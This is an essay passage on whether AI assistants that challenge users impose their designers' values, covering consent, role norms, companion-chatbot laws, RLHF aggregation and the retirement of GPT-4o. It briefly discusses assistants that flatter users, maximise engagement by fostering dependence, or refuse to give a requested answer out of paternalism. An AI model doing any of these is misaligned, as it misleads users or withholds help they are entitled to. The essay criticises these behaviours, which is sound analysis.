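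The sceptic is also largely right that comparisons don't supply the standard for separating interests from biases, since the same choices fit many such standards. But comparisons can reflect a standard that somebody has already set. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that paid raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would like to receive it. In the same way, a dog show judge ranks dogs by the breed standard and may not want to own the winner. On this view, comparisons are examples from which a reward model learns the standard. This hardly answers the sceptic, because the company set that standard when it wrote the raters' instructions.

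The inference that the designer must supply the standard is weaker, because it holds only if the standard can't come from anywhere else. There are at least four other possible sources: the users themselves, broad agreement about what people need, public deliberation and the law.

### Guidance that users authorise

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They warn that such systems become paternalistic if they contain hidden assumptions about values, push everyone towards the same few values and present this as benevolence.

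Their safeguard depends on who sets the goal. In "consented guidance", users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their own higher-order goals. In "technocratic imposition", somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister told her assistant last month to challenge her whenever she was angry with her family. The assistant then carries out her wishes when it gives answer B and asks how her sister might see the quarrel. If it gives that answer because a developer decided that everybody should value family ties, it carries out the developer's wishes instead, even if the answer does her just as much good.

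The user's authorisation is a good reply to the charge that the designer is imposing values, but it doesn't keep the designer's values out altogether, because users can authorise only what the designer offers. A woman who agrees to "a coach that supports your long-term well-being" has agreed to whatever the designer takes that to mean. She leaves much less to the designer if she asks for something specific, such as a reminder to ring her sister before midnight.

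Many people also never choose a mode. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 250 select a coach, 250 select an assistant that simply does what they ask, and 500 never open the settings. Whichever of the two modes the company makes the default would have 750 users. Anderson and colleagues therefore want audits of default settings and labels, and disclosure by companies of what each mode is optimised for.

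Thaler and Sunstein faced the same problem with cafeterias and pension plans. In *Nudge*, they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but people judge the same thing differently at different times, so somebody has to decide which judgement counts. In the invented figures, the woman chose answer A 80% of the time on the evening of the quarrel and 35% of the time a week later. She may also have asked for a coach a month earlier.

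Sunstein (2018) responded to this kind of criticism in an article with that phrase as its title. The phrase gives a fairly definite answer for people who have a clear goal beforehand, such as drivers using satellite navigation, and for people who admit to a self-control problem and want help with it. But Sunstein accepts that it may allow several answers for people who have no settled preference and would be content with whatever they were steered towards. The woman belongs in this last group if she has no settled view about how an assistant should talk to her about her family.

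In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden objects that planners are too quick to assume that people want their help. He argues that there is little evidence that people see their unhealthy choices as failures of self-control and want someone to correct them. A diner who smiles and says she really shouldn't as she orders pudding may not want help resisting it. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people's preferences are consistent.

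An assistant could follow Sugden by giving users support or the other side of the story, whichever they ask for. But the woman asked only whether she was in the wrong. The assistant has to give some answer before she can ask for a different one, and Sugden's criterion doesn't determine what that first answer should be. The criterion does count strongly against an assistant that refuses to give answer A at all.

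### Agreement about needs

Designers could also rely on what nearly everyone accepts. The well-known lists of needs overlap on health, safety and relationships. There is also some survey evidence from the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Laukkonen and colleagues summarize it as finding some universal patterns, such as the importance of social connection, alongside trade-offs that depend on people's circumstances.

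Agreement about severe harm is enough to refute the claim that the standard must be the designer's own. If an assistant urges someone who hasn't slept for three days to stop chatting and go to bed, the advice doesn't depend on the designer's views on how to live, because doctors anywhere would support it and the user can check the reasons for it.

Even with an agreed list of human needs, the designer still has to decide when a need is at risk, what to do about it, and which of two answers is better. People who agree that everyone needs sleep and friends may disagree about whether an assistant should mention bedtime at eleven at night or three in the morning, and whether to mention it at all to a nurse who works nights. They may also disagree about whether a week of talking mostly to software threatens a friendship.

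### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role instead of trying to work out each person's overall good from her preferences. They say the people the system affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

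They suggest what that ideal might include. A good assistant

- doesn't assume that it knows a person's preferences, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another;
- recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her to make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better;
- respects the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating them;
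- respects other people, so it may try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger.

These norms favour answer B in the quarrel, because in answer A the assistant claims to know that the woman was right after hearing only her side. The norms don't require the assistant to know whether reconciliation would be good for her, just as a good solicitor doesn't need a theory of the good life to treat a client well. This is an advantage over a reward model that has to score every answer on her welfare.

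However, the role itself is open to dispute. A good friend might take her side for an evening, a good mediator wouldn't, and a good servant would answer the question. A designer who decides that the product is a mediator has therefore largely decided how it will respond to her. To follow the instruction to put a person's values ahead of her immediate request, someone must also decide which of the things she cares about are values. Tan and colleagues don't claim to settle what the ideal is and want society to decide it collectively.

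Such a decision needs a procedure, and whoever organises it has to choose how to recruit the participants, word the questions and turn the answers into training data. Tan and colleagues point out that judgements need not all be given equal weight. Where people disagree about what is harmful, a developer could select raters from the people the harm would affect most, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. These rules mainly protect people from a majority that overlooks them. When the question is about one user's own good, she is the person most affected, so the same reasoning favours her judgement over that of many strangers.

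People may also fail to agree. Tan and colleagues suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, but someone has to predict what those are, and the developer is well placed to predict norms that suit it. Their other suggestion is more useful here. They think little is lost when people run AI systems with different goals, if each system has little effect on anyone except its user. One woman could have an assistant that takes her side, while another has one that doesn't. Society would then need common rules mainly for effects on other people, such as the sister, and for the conditions under which users choose their assistants.

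Tan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. This is plausible for a norm like "respect the user's autonomy", but partly because the norm is vague enough to support either of two options. The developer or an AI judge then has to choose between them.

### Laws on companion chatbots

China has gone furthest in writing such rules into law. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces them to worries about dependence, which a Chinese standards body listed as a risk of human-like AI in September 2025. Five government agencies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026) calls them the country's first dedicated effort to regulate this kind of service.

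The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They forbid providers to pander to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships (full text in Japanese translation in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A provider that rewarded its model simply for keeping lonely users talking could therefore have trouble defending its reward function.

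Other articles concern the user's freedom to leave. A provider must remind users of the time whenever they use the service continuously for more than two hours. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must also remind her prominently, such as with a pop-up, that the messages come from an AI. When she asks to leave, it must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep her there. These duties require little theory of welfare, because they inform the user and let her leave without limiting how long she stays.

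Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules don't cover question answering, work assistants or education unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules therefore might not cover a general assistant when it explains a tax form, but arguably could when the same user returns every night to talk about her sister.

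The law leaves providers to decide when pandering becomes excessive and which behaviour is a sign of dependence. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures need better definitions of their key concepts. They also find the measures' way of identifying vulnerable users too simple, and propose taking a user's mental state into account. That could protect more people, but providers would then have to judge users' mental states.

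Where the law does settle a question, the values come from the government. The same measures require training data to conform to "socialist core values" and forbid content that promotes "historical nihilism", roughly the denial of the official account of history. Rules like these replace the designer's standard with one that users may like even less. Whether a law makes a standard legitimate depends on what the law contains, how it came about, and whether people can contest it.

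California's law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The phrase only determines which products the law covers, and the law sets no standard for how well a chatbot meets those needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They must also send users they know to be minors a reminder, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

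An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version. The version that became law in October does not include this duty and does not address adults' dependence on chatbots. An adult who talks to a companion for five hours without a break would get two reminders of the time in China and none under the California law. Operators in California therefore have more room to follow their own ideas about adult users' interests, or to ignore those interests.

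Privacy law also affects how a designer can learn what helps people. In China, providers need separate consent before training on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. A developer who wanted to learn which replies had helped depressed users would probably need their consent first, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

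### Whether raw preferences are neutral

All four sources leave the designer with choices, so the sceptic may still prefer to train on people's preferences without correcting them. But that also requires someone to choose the raters, the question they answer and the responses they compare, and any of these choices can change the result.

The selection of answers can affect which one wins even if nobody's preferences change. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that standard RLHF with many raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how highly voters rank it among all the options. Suppose a third answer, C, tells the woman she was wrong. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If the company compares only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If it compares every pair equally often, A wins 60% of the time against each of the others. B wins 40%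 of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 70%, so by including C, which nobody ranks first, the company has moved B ahead of A.

Commercial aims also shape what counts as a preference. Anderson and colleagues observe that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when less would be better for the user. A company that treats a long conversation as approval of the assistant is making a profitable judgement about how to interpret people's behaviour. It therefore isn't neutral to describe training on raw data as only giving people what they want.

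The sceptic can answer that some choices are worse than others. A company that corrects preferences can overrule what people plainly want. A company that follows preferences may influence the result through its methods, but users who dislike flattery can at least vote against it and have their votes counted.

This is a fair point about a user who gives instructions to her own assistant, but a much weaker defence of training on pooled comparisons. If she contributes 50 of the million comparisons a reward model learns from, she supplies 0.005% of the data. If most people like flattery, she will get an assistant that flatters her, even if she consistently votes against it. Letting her tell the assistant "don't just take my side" gives her far more control than counting her clicks does, and developers can offer that whether or not they also correct for bias in the training data.

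### Soft and hard paternalism

Even if the designer has to supply part of the standard, using it isn't always wrong. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a useful distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a harmful choice only when the choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or when temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from the results of their fully voluntary choices.

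The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Someone is justified in pulling him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, stopping him for his own good is hard paternalism, which Mill and Feinberg both rejected.

By this distinction, telling Lonnie about the milk is barely paternalism. An assistant that refused to discuss cigarettes with the lung specialist, who knows the risks and still prefers to smoke, would be practising hard paternalism. The woman's case falls between these two. Feinberg thought that strong emotion, like ignorance and compulsion, can make a choice less voluntary, so her anger might justify a brief attempt to slow her down, but not withholding answer A if she still wanted it after calming down.

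Feinberg also held that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it must be before others have to leave it alone. A message that cuts off a sister for ever, for example, might call for a pause even if a grumble about her wouldn't. This rule is sensible, but it requires the designer to judge how angry is too angry and how bad a quarrel must be to justify a pause.

An assistant lacks a state's power to punish, and a dissatisfied user can often go elsewhere. Asking "How might she see it?" takes no choice away from anyone. But training can steer people without their knowledge. The man on the bridge feels the hand on his arm, whereas a woman whose assistant has learned never to give answer A doesn't know that anyone has intervened. The designer's values do more damage when users can't see them, so an assistant that openly disagrees and then defers to her respects her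 more than one that agrees with her on every option its developer left available.

### Whether users want a challenge

Disclosure and consent would remove most of the sceptic's worry if many people wanted an assistant that sometimes disagreed with them. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein surveyed people in six countries for *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016) and found majority support for most of the nudges they described, many of them about health. Support was clearly lower in Denmark and Hungary. But people who approve of a policy for the general public may be thinking of other people's diets rather than their own.

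The evidence about chatbots is mixed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred affirmation to condemnation, while Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions found that corrections worked better with an explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest that heavy-handed guidance would put people off, citing older psychological work on reactance, the tendency to resist pressure that seems to threaten one's freedom. They also note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it turned cold.

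None of this measures how many people would choose a coach for themselves, keep it on after it annoyed them, and be glad of it later. A company could find out by offering the mode and recording how many users switch it off in the middle of an argument. The results would be ambiguous, though, because some users would be right to switch off a bad coach.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from the models people could select in ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April. Users protested the removal at once. Some missed a tool that suited their writing or their work, and others said they had lost a friend. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and within a week they could select it again. He promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew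 it again.

Altman also wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. In his view, heavy reliance is fine if people make progress towards their own goals and become more satisfied with life over the years. It is bad if the product nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it", or if they want to use it less and feel they can't. He thus judges reliance by its effects and by the user's own standard, a position close to Thaler and Sunstein's.

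The argument continued after GPT-4o returned. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, and some users objected that the company was overriding the choice they had paid for. In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints about losing its warmth had influenced the design of newer models.

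The protesters weren't all in the same position, so the table applies each standard to two imagined protesters, as if the standard covered them. One is a retired man who talks to GPT-4o most evenings, sees his friends every week and is happy with the arrangement. The other is a student, also an adult, who talks to it until three in the morning, has stopped answering her friends and says she wishes she could cut down. Both ask OpenAI to bring the model back.

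| Standard | The retired man | The student |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask for | Restore the model | Restore the model |
| Their own second-order preferences | Restore it | Help her to use it less |
| Widely agreed needs | No objection while he sees his friends | Her sleep and friendships are at risk |
| China's measures | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use | The same, with prominent reminders that she is talking to an AI, and a possible violation if the service induced her dependence |
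| California's SB 243 | No duty concerning his attachment | No duty concerning hers |
| The role of a good assistant | Respect a habit that fits his values | Point out the conflict with what she values and leave the decision to her |
| Soft paternalism | Leave him alone | Intervene only if her use isn't voluntary enough |

Nothing in the table supports taking the model away from the retired man for his own good. People who find his attachment sad may be applying their own idea of friendship, which is the kind of value the sceptic wants to keep out. The standards disagree about the student, but several support helping her, and her own wish to cut down is the least controversial reason to do so. A developer can act on that wish without deciding whether friendship with software is worthwhile.

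OpenAI couldn't tell from the protests how many people resembled each of them. People attached enough to protest are also a poor sample of the model's users. By removing the model overnight, OpenAI treated the two alike. A sudden loss may harm even the student in ways a gradual change wouldn't, particularly if she turned to the model because she had nobody else to talk to. Khader warns outsiders not to mistake that kind of circumstance for a preference. China's measures require providers to give advance notice where possible when they end a service, although replacing one model inside a continuing product might not count.

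OpenAI also restored the model in a way that had little to do with anyone's interests. Only paying subscribers got it back, although a lonely person without $20 a month may have missed it just as much. This restriction also makes the later figure of 0.1% hard to interpret, since most users could no longer choose the model. The figure shows that few people were still using GPT-4o, but not whether they would be better off without it. To find that out, OpenAI could have surveyed volunteers about their sleep, friendships and satisfaction with life before the retirement in February and again some months later.
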